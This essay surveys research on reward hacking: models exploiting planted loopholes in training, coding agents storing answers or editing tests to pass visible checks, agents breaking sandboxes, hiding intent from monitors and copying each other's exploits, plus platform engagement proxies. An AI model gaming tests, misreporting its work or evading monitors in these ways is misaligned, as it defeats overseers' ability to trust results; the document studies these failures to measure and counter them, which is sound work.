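How often a model exploits loopholes at the start of training does not by itself determine when exploits take over. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) carried out 325 training runs with models of 0.6 and 4 billion parameters on programming problems with two planted loopholes. They recorded the first step at which half of all attempts were exploits. Some models that exploited more at the start reached this point later. Drawing more attempts per problem made it come sooner, as did ordering the problems from easy to hard, and identical runs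 differed by chance. Using a simulator fitted to earlier runs, they found orderings of the same problems that allowed training to continue 96.6% longer before exploits took over. The number of training steps is therefore a poor measure of optimization pressure on its own.

### Rewarding only the tests that the model can see

The widest gap between proxy and goal comes from a small experiment by Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *HACKTRACE*. They trained Qwen3.5-4B on short Python exercises, showing it one test for each and hiding the others. They rewarded it for passing the visible test, with a very small penalty for long code. They ran the training ten times, changing only the random seed.

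After 120 steps, seven of the ten models passed the visible test on 90 to 100% of 60 new exercises but passed all the tests on only one (1.7%). Two other models had collapsed and passed nothing. The last passed the visible test 8% of the time and never passed the full set. The length penalty may have encouraged the exploits, since a stored answer is usually shorter than a working program.

Jiang and colleagues then repeated the ten runs with a penalty based on a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activity when the model is asked whether it responded truthfully. Averaged over all ten runs, visible passes fell from 68% to 50%, while passes on the full set of tests rose from about 1% to 29%. Anyone who judged the two sets of runs by the proxy would have preferred the worse one. Two of the penalized models still counted as exploiting, and one collapsed.

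Their larger experiments trained Qwen3-8B on competition programming problems, with instructions stating that a program that recognized the example inputs would count as a success. Before any reinforcement learning, that sentence raised the share of attempts that took such a shortcut from under 1% to about 22%. These runs therefore tested the effect of training on a model that had already been told about the shortcut. Without a penalty, more than 80% of passing solutions were exploits, and only 5 to 8% of attempts passed honestly. With a strong enough penalty from a monitor that read the model's internal activity as it wrote, exploits fell to between 1 and 5% of passing solutions, and honest passes rose to between 27 and 32% of attempts. Only about half of those honest passes also passed the hidden tests.

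Larger penalties made exploits much less common. In some runs the researchers mixed in problems whose visible tests demanded a wrong answer, so no honest program could pass. At the lowest penalty, an exploit that the monitor caught still earned a reward of about 0.56, while an honest failure earned slightly less than zero, and 81% of passing solutions were exploits. Doubling the penalty reduced that share to 30%, and a penalty twenty times the lowest reduced it to 3%.

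In the number puzzle, a light penalty was enough to bring exploits below 20%. Khalifa and colleagues cut the reward for an exploit from 1 to 0.75. The penalty probably worked because honest work could compete with the reduced reward. A model can learn to solve most of the puzzles, whereas most honest attempts at the competition problems fail.

A penalty is itself a measure, and models can learn to exploit it too. When Jiang and colleagues based the penalty on a detector that only counted words and phrases, the models largely stopped writing the code comments that had revealed their exploits. Late in training, 46% of their passing solutions were exploits again. One of the probes instead penalized honest code so heavily that the penalty outweighed the reward for passing. By step 360, the models trained against it submitted an empty program on 90% of problems. Similarly, in the number puzzle,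 a stern instruction not to tamper stopped the exploits but reduced the true reward to zero.

### Reward models and the rise-and-fall curve

Earlier experiments of this kind used a learned reward model as the proxy, without a deliberately planted loophole. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a large reward model in place of human judges and called its score the gold reward. They trained smaller reward models on its labels, then optimized a language model against one of the smaller ones. The gold reward rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score kept rising.

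Let *d* be the square root of the KL divergence from the base policy, and set the base policy's gold reward to zero. Their results fit the curves

gold reward = *d*(*α* − *βd*) for picking the best of *n* outputs, and

gold reward = *d*(*α* − *β* log *d*) for reinforcement learning,

where *α* reflects the early gain and *β* how fast it wears off. The first curve peaks at *d* = *α*/2*β* and is back at zero at twice that distance. The second peaks at *d* = *e*^(*α*/*β* − 1) and returns to zero about 2.7 times as far out as its peak. An early note by OpenAI put the usual turning point for reinforcement learning at a KL divergence of around 10 nats, the natural-logarithm unit. Someone picking the best of *n* outputs would need *n* to be about 60,000 to go as far.

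Larger reward models and more reward-model training data both raised the peak. A larger language model did not exploit the proxy more, which surprised Gao and colleagues. A model with 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same distance as one with 1.2 billion and had nearly the same gap between proxy and gold reward. A KL penalty made the run stop earlier on the same curve but did not raise the curve. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that later work found the same rise and fall in methods without a separate reward model, and that the 2022 experiments produced no explicit law for the effect of more preference data.

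The fall is not universal. Wahi gives the simple case of a proxy that overrates every output by the same amount, which ranks outputs correctly and so never leads selection astray. In practice the gold reward may also just level off, as Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, found with models of 1 to 1.7 billion parameters. They calculated the share of the proxy's gain that the gold reward did not match,

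1 − (gain in gold reward)/(gain in proxy),

with both gains in standard deviations. In one run this share was only 7% at step 50, so nearly all of the early gain was real. The gold reward stopped rising at step 370 while the proxy went on, and by step 600 the unmatched share was 39%. Across the four pairings of language model and reward model that they trained, it ended between 41 and 66%. They attribute the plateau to their KL penalty. A run with a looser penalty showed a slight fall, while most of the runs by Gao and colleagues had no such penalty.

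An average score can stay level while particular goods get worse. Wang, Du and colleagues compared two reward models of equal accuracy, neither of which checked facts. One gave higher scores to confident detail, and language models trained on it made up details about nonexistent studies, laws and companies in 97 to 100% of tests, up from 83 and 95%. The other gave higher scores to signs of diligence, and language models trained on it mostly explained how to look up an answer instead of giving one. They left 67 and 98% of plain factual questions unanswered, up from 10 and 21%. The share of correct answers fell in all four pairings of reward model and language model, in the worst case from 35% to 2%.

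One fault, adopting a wrong answer that the user had suggested, was about as common in the language models after training as before. Both reward models scored such answers much like any others, so training did not push the language models to produce more or fewer of them. This matches the case of free disposal, in which the proxy neither protects nor reduces the omitted good.

*Better Call Reward* (2026) reports that when a model was trained on legal reasoning, its proxy score rose while its accuracy on 320 held-out questions fell by 43 percentage points, with 141 answers going from right to wrong and 4 from wrong to right. Accuracy seems to have started falling early in training. On a set of 84 questions, it dropped from 50% at step 15 to 33% at step 45 of 476. The answers became longer and included more citations and legal phrasing, which the model evidently learned more easily than better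 legal reasoning.

### Laboratory training and the limits of small experiments

Models also find loopholes that nobody planted for an experiment. Khalifa and colleagues summarize 2025 work by Baker and co-authors at OpenAI, in which a reasoning model in training on coding tasks first learned to tamper openly with the code that graded it. With further optimization, it kept exploiting but no longer revealed its intentions in its written reasoning. Deng and colleagues connect this concealment to training in which the reward also depends on what a monitor flags. They also cite a 2026 report from Anthropic that exploits and loopholes had begun to appear faster than they could be filtered or fixed. Such reports are better evidence that exploits arise in practice than of how much honest work they displace, because the true reward in these environments is hard to compute.

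The controlled experiments, by contrast, are limited by their small models, most of which have 8 billion parameters or fewer, far below the leading commercial systems. In the discovery-cost model, greater capability can favour either honest work or exploits. The 2022 finding that larger language models exploited a reward model no more than smaller ones comes from only two model sizes, in a setting where the models could not cheat by editing files.

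Researchers who plant a loophole also choose how easy it is to find. Editable tests, a fixed bonus for self-praise and instructions that permit stored answers all make discovery easier. An exploit rate of 96% shows that training can greatly amplify a small initial tendency, but it is not an estimate of how often ordinary training goes wrong. The number puzzle also involves open tampering in a single reply, whereas a coding agent in practice may take many steps and have subtler options.

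The true reward also measures only part of what people want. In the puzzle it covers only correctness, while people who commission software also want it to be secure and easy to maintain. These experiments cannot show whether training preserves those qualities. Where the true reward is another model's score, it may miss the same flaws as the proxy. Wang, Du and colleagues checked their gold reward against two judges from an unrelated family of models, which agreed with it on 85% and 86% of pairs. An exploit that fooled the proxy, the gold reward and both judges would still have counted as an improvement.

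## Tests of released coding agents: passing tests and correct code

Outsiders can seldom observe the training of a commercial coding agent, but they can give the released agent a task and check the result more thoroughly than the agent can. Training is over by then, so the remaining optimization pressure comes from the agent running the tests and revising its code, and from any procedure that selects among its attempts.

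### Programs that pass the visible tests

In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) asked agents to build 30 programs from written specifications, ranging from a parser for the JSON data format (about 1,500 lines in the reference version) to an operating-system kernel (about 110,000 lines). The agents could run visible tests, each of which checked one feature. The held-out tests combined the same features. For a database, separate visible tests checked that a query could join two tables, group the rows and filter the groups, while a held-out test did all three in one query. The specifications require such combinations to work, and a reference program passes both sets of tests, so the tasks are possible.

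Most agents scored close to perfect on the visible tests, but their scores on the held-out tests were lower and varied much more. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running the model Opus 4.6, scored roughly 43 to 48 percentage points lower on the held-out tests than on the visible ones under each of three search procedures that directed it.

The gap was larger for longer programs. Its 90th percentile, the level that only a tenth of runs exceed, rose by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in the length of the reference program (the abstract gives 28). Zhao and colleagues report that the average gap grew too, but give no slope for it. Length predicts the gap only loosely, with an *R*² of 0.21. The largest gap was 21 points for programs under 10,000 lines and 100 points for those above 25,000 lines, meaning that a program passed every visible test and failed every held-out one.

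The typical gap stayed above zero however long the search ran, and it grew in the later steps for Codex (OpenAI's coding agent) and Claude Code. The worst gaps often grew as well. In one run where the gap grew, Codex had to write a C compiler, a program that translates C code into machine instructions. It first produced a real compiler of 7,900 lines, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. Later it ran the visible test programs through a compiler already installed on the computer, stored the outputs in a 2,900-line table, and looked them up when needed. This version passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones. The search procedure selected by visible score, so it chose the table over the working compiler.

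An earlier study by the same group, printed as an appendix, found a steadier effect of search length. The researchers gave three models 100 steps to speed up small routines for graphics processors, and checked whether training a whole neural network with those routines also became faster. Success on the isolated routines exceeded success on real training by 26 points at step 10 and 58 points at step 100. Some of this gap may not come from exploits, because speeding up a routine that takes little of the total running time barely speeds up training.

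### Gaming or unfinished work

Zhao and colleagues count every positive gap as reward hacking, reasoning that a program that meets the specification would pass both sets of tests. But a gap alone does not show that an agent took a shortcut. An honest programmer who runs out of skill or time will also do better on tests of single features than on tests of combined features, which are harder.

Several of Zhao and colleagues' own results suggest that much of the gap comes from unfinished work. Weaker models had larger gaps than stronger ones, although their visible scores were nearly the same. When the researchers read the code, they found few deliberate exploits. The most common fault was that an agent had written separate code for each feature, with no shared record of tables and columns to connect them. One such database passed all its visible tests but only 35% of the held-out ones.

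This fault resembles the video maker's choice between research and polishing the opening. Separate pieces of code raise the visible score and produce part of a working database, while a shared design mainly improves the part that the visible tests don't cover. An agent working towards the visible score has little reason to build the shared design, even if it never tries to deceive anyone.

Zhao and colleagues tried adding tests of combinations to the visible set. This should close the gap if agents can build the combinations but have no reason to. On the database task, the gap narrowed from 35 points to 9, but that task has only 11 held-out tests, so the improvement is about three tests. The gap widened by 25 points on the C compiler and barely changed on several other tasks. The missing incentive therefore explains some of the gap, and the difficulty of the work probably explains much of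 the rest.

The gap is also a poor guide to quality. A program that does not work at all fails both sets of tests and has a gap of zero. Codex's real compiler had a gap of only 10 points but failed more than half of the held-out tests. A buyer would learn more from the held-out score.

A good that the tests omit can be missing even when people supervise the work closely. Opus 4.6 wrote another C compiler, of 186,000 lines, under continuous human guidance. Its developers checked it against a standard suite of more than 900 programs, and it passes them all. On SpecBench it passed 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the held-out ones. Nearly all its failures came from accepting invalid programs, such as one that gives three arguments to a function that takes two. Rejecting such programs takes separate work, and the developers had no measure of it because the standard suite contains only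 valid programs. The held-out score also overstates how well the compiler does on new tests, since 150 of the 299 held-out tests came from the suite that the developers had already used. It passed about two thirds of the other 149.

### When the only way to pass is to cheat

Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, distinguished exploits from poor work without judging the code, by making the tests impossible to pass honestly. They used tasks from LiveCodeBench, a set of programming puzzles, and SWE-bench, a set of user-reported faults in open-source software, and altered the tests to contradict the written descriptions. In one version they changed a single expected answer, and in another they added a test that contradicted an existing one. They instructed the agent to follow the description, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if a test was wrong. Any agent that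 passed had therefore broken its instructions.

GPT-5 passed 76% of the SWE-bench tasks with one altered answer and 54% of those with contradictory tests, but only 2.9% of the puzzles with one altered answer. More capable models generally cheated more. Anthropic's models were a partial exception, since Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 cheated less than the older Sonnet 3.7. Some agents edited the tests. Others wrote code that recognised a test's input, or that counted its calls and gave a different answer the second time. A few returned an object that the computer treats as equal to anything.

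Small changes to the conditions could greatly change how often agents cheated. On the puzzles with contradictory tests, GPT-5 cheated on 92% under looser instructions and on 1% under the strictest, although the wording made no significant difference to its results on the original puzzles. OpenAI's o3 still cheated on 33% under the strictest instructions. On SWE-bench tasks with contradictory tests, Zhong and colleagues also gave agents a phrase they could use to end the session and call for a human. This cut GPT-5's cheating rate from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, but had much less effect on Opus 4.1. Averaged over all models, letting agents submit again after a failure raised the pass rate on the original tasks from 80% to 83% and the cheating rate on the contradictory ones from 33% to 38%.

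### Why stronger models look better in one test and worse in the other

Stronger models had smaller gaps in SpecBench but generally cheated more in ImpossibleBench. Both can be true of the same models because SpecBench's tests can be passed honestly, so skill goes partly into building the program properly. In ImpossibleBench, as with the impossible task in the pass-or-fail selection example, there is no honest way to pass, so skill helps only with the exploit.

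Suppose a strong model solves 80% of ordinary tasks honestly and cheats on half of those it cannot solve, while a weak model solves 30% and cheats on a fifth of the rest.

| | Strong model | Weak model |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tasks solved honestly | 80% | 30% |
| Ordinary tasks passed by cheating | 10% | 14% |
| Share of ordinary passes that are exploits | 11% | 32% |
| Impossible tasks passed | 50% | 20% |

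The strong model cheats far more often when it cannot solve a task, yet a larger share of its passes on ordinary tasks are genuine. If the tasks become harder and its honest success rate drops to 30%, exploits rise to 54% of its passes. Estimating how often passes on ordinary tasks are false therefore requires knowing how often the model cannot solve those tasks honestly, as well as its cheating rate on impossible tasks.

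The two benchmarks also measure different things. Most of the SpecBench gap comes from incomplete programs, while an ImpossibleBench pass always involves an exploit. A model could improve on both by becoming more skilled and more willing to report a faulty test.

Some newer models cheat less. *Reward Hacking*, an online summary of Anthropic's findings on Claude Mythos Preview from April 2026, gives that model a cheating rate of 37.5% on impossible coding problems, compared with 45% for the older Opus 4.6. When the prompt discouraged cheating, the rates fell to 20% for Mythos Preview and 37.5% for Opus 4.6. But an instruction that works for one model may not work for another. On impossible tasks that involved operating a computer through its screen, the rate with the same kind of prompt fell from 13.3% to 3.8% for Mythos Preview but rose from 24% to 31.6% for Opus 4.6.

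The most recent figures are for a different kind of rule-breaking, in which a model uses files or credentials from outside its sandbox, a closed-off computing environment. Anthropic tested its models in more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, most of which could not be solved from inside it. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 broke this rule in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 39% for Mythos 5. The drop shows that rule-breaking need not rise with capability, but these figures don't measure how often the models exploit coding tests. Mythos 5.2 also said more often than earlier models that it suspected it was being evaluated, which makes its behaviour in ordinary use harder to predict.

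### What human maintainers reject

A correct program can still lack things its users want. In March 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published a study in which four open-source maintainers, the people who decide what goes into the software, reviewed 296 changes written by AI. The maintainers came from three SWE-bench projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) and did not know whether a person or a model had written each change. The changes came from five models, the latest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5. For the main comparison, METR used changes that had passed the automated tests.

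The maintainers also reviewed 47 changes that people had written and the projects had already accepted. They accepted only 68% of these, so some rejections reflect differences of taste or changes in standards. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%. Acceptance rates were about 35 percentage points below the automated scores before this adjustment and about 24 points below after it. Even with the adjustment, the projects would not have accepted about half of the changes that passed the tests.

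The reasons for rejection fall into two groups. Some changes did not fix the reported fault, or broke something else. The tests missed these failures of correctness, but more or better tests could catch them. Other changes worked but were long-winded or ignored the project's conventions. Readable code is an omitted good that no test of a program's behaviour can measure, and producing it takes effort that adds nothing to the score.

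Models differed in how often their changes failed the automated tests and how often they failed on quality alone. Claude Opus 4's changes were accepted barely more often than Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, but more of them failed on quality alone and fewer failed the tests. Sonnet 4.5 then improved mostly in quality, so quality, which the tests did not measure, did not have to decline as test scores rose. GPT-5 was substantially weaker on quality than Anthropic's models. METR did not know how much weight each developer had given to readable code in training, so these comparisons cannot establish why the models differed.

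SWE-bench normally hides its tests from the agent, so the gap in METR's study did not come from agents fitting their code to visible tests. Their earlier training may have rewarded passing similar tests, though. Hiding tests protects against hard-coded answers, but it does not make the tests cover everything a maintainer cares about.

METR warns against treating the gap as a limit on what the models can do. The agents had one attempt, whereas a human developer would revise after feedback, and better prompting might have prevented many of the rejections. The maintainers lacked the automated checks they normally use. The models are more than a year old, and the tasks were small, with the human versions changing about 17 lines on average. Acceptance rates rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, but the difference shrinks to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, when METR includes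 only the leading model of each period. The study is therefore good evidence that test scores overstated how usable the code was, but weak evidence that acceptance rates rose more slowly.

### When one agent copies another's exploit

Agents that share their work can learn an exploit from one another and so skip the search in the discovery-cost model. This happened in a group of 100 agents at Google DeepMind that were asked to prove mathematical statements in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* reports that one agent noticed it could redefine the symbols in a statement, so that an unproven conjecture became trivially true. The system automatically saved accepted proofs in a shared library, where other agents found the false ones while looking for good techniques. tbreak reports that the group had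 solved 37 problems honestly and used the exploit to clear the remaining 34 in 27 minutes. About a quarter of the agents objected or warned the others, but they could not stop it. This was a single run, so it cannot show how many agents would have found the exploit on their own.

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested whether agents copy each other's cheating in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, most of them running OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna. Each agent received an ImpossibleBench puzzle with a faulty test. Agents were not allowed to write code for particular test inputs, but they could stop and report the fault. Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated. Agents in teams could read their teammates' submissions and see whether each had been accepted. Of those that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest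 work.

Copying could spread because the record gives agents a method, so they don't have to discover one themselves. Consistent with this, most agents copied a cheat even when the record marked it as rejected. But agents may also take the record as permission to cheat, and several comparisons suggest that permission is the stronger influence. Showing lone agents a working cheat, without saying who wrote it, raised the number that cheated from 4 to 12 in 60. When lone agents were told that code passing the visible tests counts as accepted, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 without that sentence, although the sentence gave them no method. Adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%, although agents could still see the code.

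The exploit in these puzzles is also easy to invent, since an agent only has to return the wrong answer that the test expects. Copying it therefore saves little effort. The experiments are strong evidence that agents copy exploits, but only partial evidence that they do so because it saves effort.

Agents did not always copy the cheat. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. When an honest agent posted a warning before any acceptance, cheating fell from 61 to 12 agents in 80, and a second warning reduced it to 2. Once the record marked the cheat as accepted, 82% cheated despite a warning. On a new problem in the same conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of the others. When a new agent took over with only written notes, the figures were 39% and 32%.

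*Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* used less obvious exploits, which makes it better evidence about discovery. In one, the agent adds a configuration file that changes failed tests to passes in the report. Small models that had learned this exploit in training supplied examples from other tasks, which stronger models read before writing their own code. The share of Claude Opus 4.7's submissions that were exploits was 51.5% with three examples and 84.9% with ten. Examples from models that had not gone through the full training produced almost no copying. Most of the openly available models that read the examples did not copy the exploit, perhaps because some could not make it work.

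The paper also derives when copying grows. Let *x* be the small share of passing submissions that are exploits, and let each agent read *k* of them. The chance of seeing an exploit is about *kx*. If an agent that sees one then writes an exploit with probability *θ*, and agents without such examples pass honestly at rate *u*, the next round's share is about *Rx*, where

*R* = *kθ*/*u*.

The exploit spreads if *R* is above 1 and dies out if it is below. If agents read five submissions and *θ* is 0.1, *R* is 0.56 on easy tasks with an honest pass rate of 90%, so the exploit dies out. On hard tasks with a pass rate of 30%, *R* is 1.67, so it spreads. The experiments fit this pattern. Honest solutions generally diluted the exploits over the full set of tasks, but on hard tasks some chains of agents kept copying them, or copied them more, after the original source had left.

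Failure can also lead an agent that rarely copies to do so more often. GPT-5.5 used the exploit in fewer than 1% of its first attempts. On tasks that it failed at first and could retry, the rate was 14.5% after three examples of the configuration file and 24.9% after ten.

### Held-out tests and stronger verifiers

Visible tests are a proxy, but programmers also use them to find mistakes in honest work. Zhong and colleagues found that hiding the tests reduced successful cheating to almost nothing but also lowered performance on the original tasks. Giving agents read-only access to the tests restored honest performance and stopped one form of cheating, though agents could still write code for particular inputs. A team can keep both benefits by showing the agent some tests and holding others back, provided that the team does not use the held-out scores to choose among attempts, which would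 make those tests part of the proxy.

Checking how an agent reached its result can help during training. In *The Verification Horizon* (2026), the Qwen Team describes a monitor that checked the agent's commands, file edits and internet use, and penalized shortcuts such as looking up a fix that a human had already published. A reviewing agent regularly examined new attempts, and the team added any new shortcuts it found to the monitor's list. The table averages the results over three versions of SWE-bench.

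| Share of tasks | Trained without the monitor | Trained with the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Passed with a known shortcut | 28.6% | 0.6% |
| Passed without a known shortcut | 40.2% | 60.5% |
| Passed in total | 68.8% | 61.1% |

Total passes fell by almost eight points while passes without a known shortcut rose by twenty, so a developer who looked only at test results would have chosen the worse model. But the twenty-point rise depends on how the monitor defines a shortcut, and a pass that used a trick the monitor missed would be counted as a pass without one.

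The Qwen Team also looked for faulty tasks in its training data. Tasks that the model never solved were much more likely than others to have unclear instructions or tests that didn't match the instructions. An agent may have no honest way to earn the reward on such tasks, which makes them accidental versions of the tasks in ImpossibleBench. Training on a filtered set gave better results on two benchmarks and similar results on a third. Removing impossible tasks therefore seems to be a precaution that doesn't hurt performance, although the team did not measure its separate effect on exploits.

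AI reviewers can catch exploits after the fact, but not reliably. Zhong and colleagues found that language models detected 86 to 89% of cheating on the puzzles but only 42 to 65% on the more complex SWE-bench tasks. In the experiments on transmissible exploits, separate reviewers blocked most exploits but also rejected some genuine solutions. Most reviewers let more exploits through when they could see that the code had passed its tests. Blocking an exploit may not stop other agents from copying it. Vaid's reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat in the record cheated themselves. Vaid recommends marking work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests, and leaves open whether deleting rejected cheats from the record would help.

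The Qwen Team concludes that no fixed reward can stay effective as models improve, and that developers must keep revising their verifiers. The model found shortcuts that the team had not foreseen, which is a good reason to keep revising. But the experiment compared a monitor that the team kept updating with no monitor at all, so it cannot show how quickly a fixed monitor would fail.

Better checks against exploits would still leave out much of what METR's maintainers wanted. To assess qualities that tests cannot cover, the Qwen Team labelled users' replies in 125,528 working sessions with a coding assistant. After the opening request, 20% of replies expressed dissatisfaction and 3.5% expressed approval. Training on these reactions improved results on five internal benchmarks, by 13.3 points on one. User reactions can reflect clarity and convenience as well as correctness, but they are also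 a proxy, because users don't complain about faults they haven't noticed.

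## Platform and chatbot evidence: engagement and satisfaction

Online platforms can record clicks, viewing time and return visits at almost no cost, and good videos raise these measures along with satisfaction. But other methods raise the measures without raising satisfaction. Misleading titles, known as clickbait, attract clicks, and compulsive formats, such as videos that start by themselves, remove the moments when a viewer might decide to stop. Provocation draws replies from angry readers. Chatbots can flatter users, winning approval by telling them what they want to hear.

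### Wanting more and failing to stop

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, model a platform that wants to make its users happy but can observe only how much they watch. In the model, each user has an impulsive self, which takes the next item whenever the current one appeals to it, and a reflective self, which compares the items with other uses of the time. The reflective self's preferences count as what the user really wants.

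An item is worth *v* on average to the reflective self, and the time it takes would be worth *W* elsewhere. After each item, the user still wants another with probability *q*. Once that interest has gone, further items are worth nothing, but with probability *p* an item triggers the impulse to continue anyway. Kleinberg and colleagues call *p* "moreishness", as with potato chips. The expected number of items watched, *T*, and their net value to the user, *S*, are

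*T* = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

*S* = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *Wp*/(1 − *p*).

In each line, the first term comes from items the user wants and the second from items watched on impulse. The reflective self foresees both and stays off the platform if *S* would be negative.

Suppose *W* is 1, each video is worth 1.5, and a viewer wants 10 videos on average (*q* = 0.9). The table compares four changes that each raise viewing by 40%.

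| Change to the videos | Value of each (*v*) | Moreishness (*p*) | Videos watched | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| More of them worth watching | 1.5 | 0 | 14 | 7 |
| More compulsive and also better | 1.82 | 0.8 | 14 | 4.2 |
| More compulsive | 1.5 | 0.8 | 14 | 1 |
| Padded, so that 14 give what 10 gave | 1.07 | 0 | 14 | 1 |

A platform that counts only videos watched cannot tell these changes apart, although one raises the viewer's net value by 2 and two others cut it by four fifths. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that maximizing engagement can lead a platform away from the most valuable content in only two ways. The most engaging content either is more moreish or holds users' interest for longer while giving them less per item, as a series of instructional videos does when one short video would be enough.

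If the platform keeps making the videos more compulsive and changes nothing else, viewing rises steadily to a peak of 15 videos at *p* = 0.83, where the viewer's net value from the visit falls to zero. Beyond that point, the viewer stops visiting.

Moreishness is not always bad, because whatever makes a video hard to leave may also make it more enjoyable. If *v* = 1.5 + 0.4*p*, raising *p* to 0.5 increases viewing from 10 videos to 11 and net value from 5 to its peak of 6. Raising *p* further increases viewing to about 19 videos but reduces net value to zero. Engagement is therefore a good guide to net value only until *p* reaches 0.5.

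In the model, maximizing engagement does the user little harm if no content is very moreish and all items are worth about the same. For example, if every video is worth 1.5 and *p* is never above 0.1, the user loses at most 0.17.

### What Netflix gains from better matching

Recommending a film that suits the viewer is a likely example of shared activity. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much viewing such matching produces at Netflix. The researchers modeled the daily choices of two million users among the roughly 7,000 titles available in the United States, then simulated replacing Netflix's recommender with simpler ones. Engagement would fall by 4% under matrix factorization, which infers people's tastes from patterns in their past choices and which Netflix used about ten years earlier. It would fall by 12% if Netflix recommended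 the most popular titles, and by 16% if it recommended titles at random.

To check the model, they ran a randomized experiment that showed some users more or fewer titles of particular kinds. The model's predictions of how viewing would shift between titles had a correlation of 0.86 with the observed shifts.

They also compared users who received a recommendation for a title with average users who did not. Existing taste accounted for 51.3% of the difference in viewing, and the effect a recommendation would have on anyone accounted for 6.8%. The remaining 41.9% came from recommending the title to people who were more influenced by the recommendation than most. This would be expected if the recommender helps people find things they like, but it does not rule out compulsion, since people may also respond strongly to whatever they find hardest to resist.

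Netflix's current recommender also spread viewing across a wider range of titles than the popularity and matrix-factorization methods did. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's recommendation example, revenue and diversity compete for a fixed amount of attention, but better matching at Netflix increased both engagement and diversity.

However, the 4% to 16% range measures the proxy, not what viewers gained. Zielnicki and colleagues, most of whom worked for Netflix, note that engagement and diversity correlate strongly with long-term satisfaction and retention. They treat these measures as a guide to the recommender's value to the company, but decline to make precise claims about its value to users.

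The benefit is easier to estimate where people pay for each thing they choose. Uğurel and Yabe (2026), in *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior*, describe a large field experiment by Donnelly and co-authors, which Zielnicki and colleagues list as a study of the online retailer Wayfair. Compared with a bestseller list, personalized rankings substantially raised consumer surplus, the value buyers get beyond the price they pay, though some buyers gained much more than others.

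### What Twitter's ranking selected

In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023), Milli, Carroll and colleagues asked Twitter users directly whether they want what the ranking shows them. They recruited 806 American users in February 2023 and collected two sets of tweets for each person: the first ten that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown, and the ten most recent from accounts the person followed. Participants then rated the tweets from both sets in a single random order.

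Overall, people wanted to see the tweets chosen by the ranking slightly more than the recent ones, by 0.06 standard deviations. For political tweets, they wanted to see the ranked ones less, by 0.18 standard deviations. Twitter's own experiments had shown that the ranking increases time on the platform. Engagement was therefore still weakly linked to stated preferences overall, but not for political tweets.

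Provocation is a plausible reason. Tweets chosen by the ranking expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations overall and 0.75 among political tweets. They were also more partisan and more hostile to the reader's political opponents, both by 0.24 standard deviations, and left readers with a lower opinion of those opponents.

Milli and colleagues then re-ranked each person's roughly 20 tweets by how much the person said they wanted to see them. The new top ten contained less anger and less partisan content, but almost entirely because it dropped tweets by the person's opponents and tweets that attacked the person's own side. Hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. Stated preference is thus a proxy too, and it can omit goods such as hearing from people one disagrees with. Breaking ties in favour of less hostile tweets greatly reduced hostility without showing people more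 from their own side.

The audit is good evidence of what the ranking selected at one moment but weaker evidence of lasting harm. The participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users overall, and they rated every tweet instead of scrolling past some. Milli and colleagues also cite experiments on Facebook and Instagram that changed the ranking for up to three months and found no significant effect on political polarization.

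### Paying people to use less

If people watch some content on impulse, as in Kleinberg and colleagues' model, they should want ways to restrain themselves. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021), in *Digital Addiction*, tested this in 2020 with about 2,000 American adults. An app recorded how long each person spent on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. It let a randomly chosen group set daily time limits, most of which they could not immediately override. Without being paid to do so, 78% set limits that restricted their use. Average use in the group fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks. Participants were willing to give up $4.20 on average for three weeks of access to the limits, which would make little sense if they wanted every minute of their current use.

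Another randomly assigned treatment paid people $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use. Over three weeks, use fell by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. In the fourth to sixth weeks after the payments ended, it was still 12 minutes a day below the control group's, so present use appears to increase later use. Combining the two results in an economic model, Allcott and colleagues estimate that self-control problems cause 31% of use. This is close to the example's share of impulsive videos, 4 out of 14, but it does not show that the loss of value is as large as in the example, because the loss also depends on how much the wanted use is worth.

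In *Digital addiction*, a later summary of the experiment, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) put the loss from this overuse at about $20 billion a year across American social media users. They also cite estimates that single platforms provide American users with between $50 billion and more than $300 billion of consumer surplus a year. People can therefore use a platform more than they want and still be better off with it than without it. Overuse also varied widely, with self-control problems adding less than 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%.

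The participants had chosen to join, and the surveys guided them through setting their limits, which probably increased the effect. The experiment also took place early in the pandemic and before short videos became so common. Reweighting the sample to resemble the American population raised the estimated share of use due to self-control problems.

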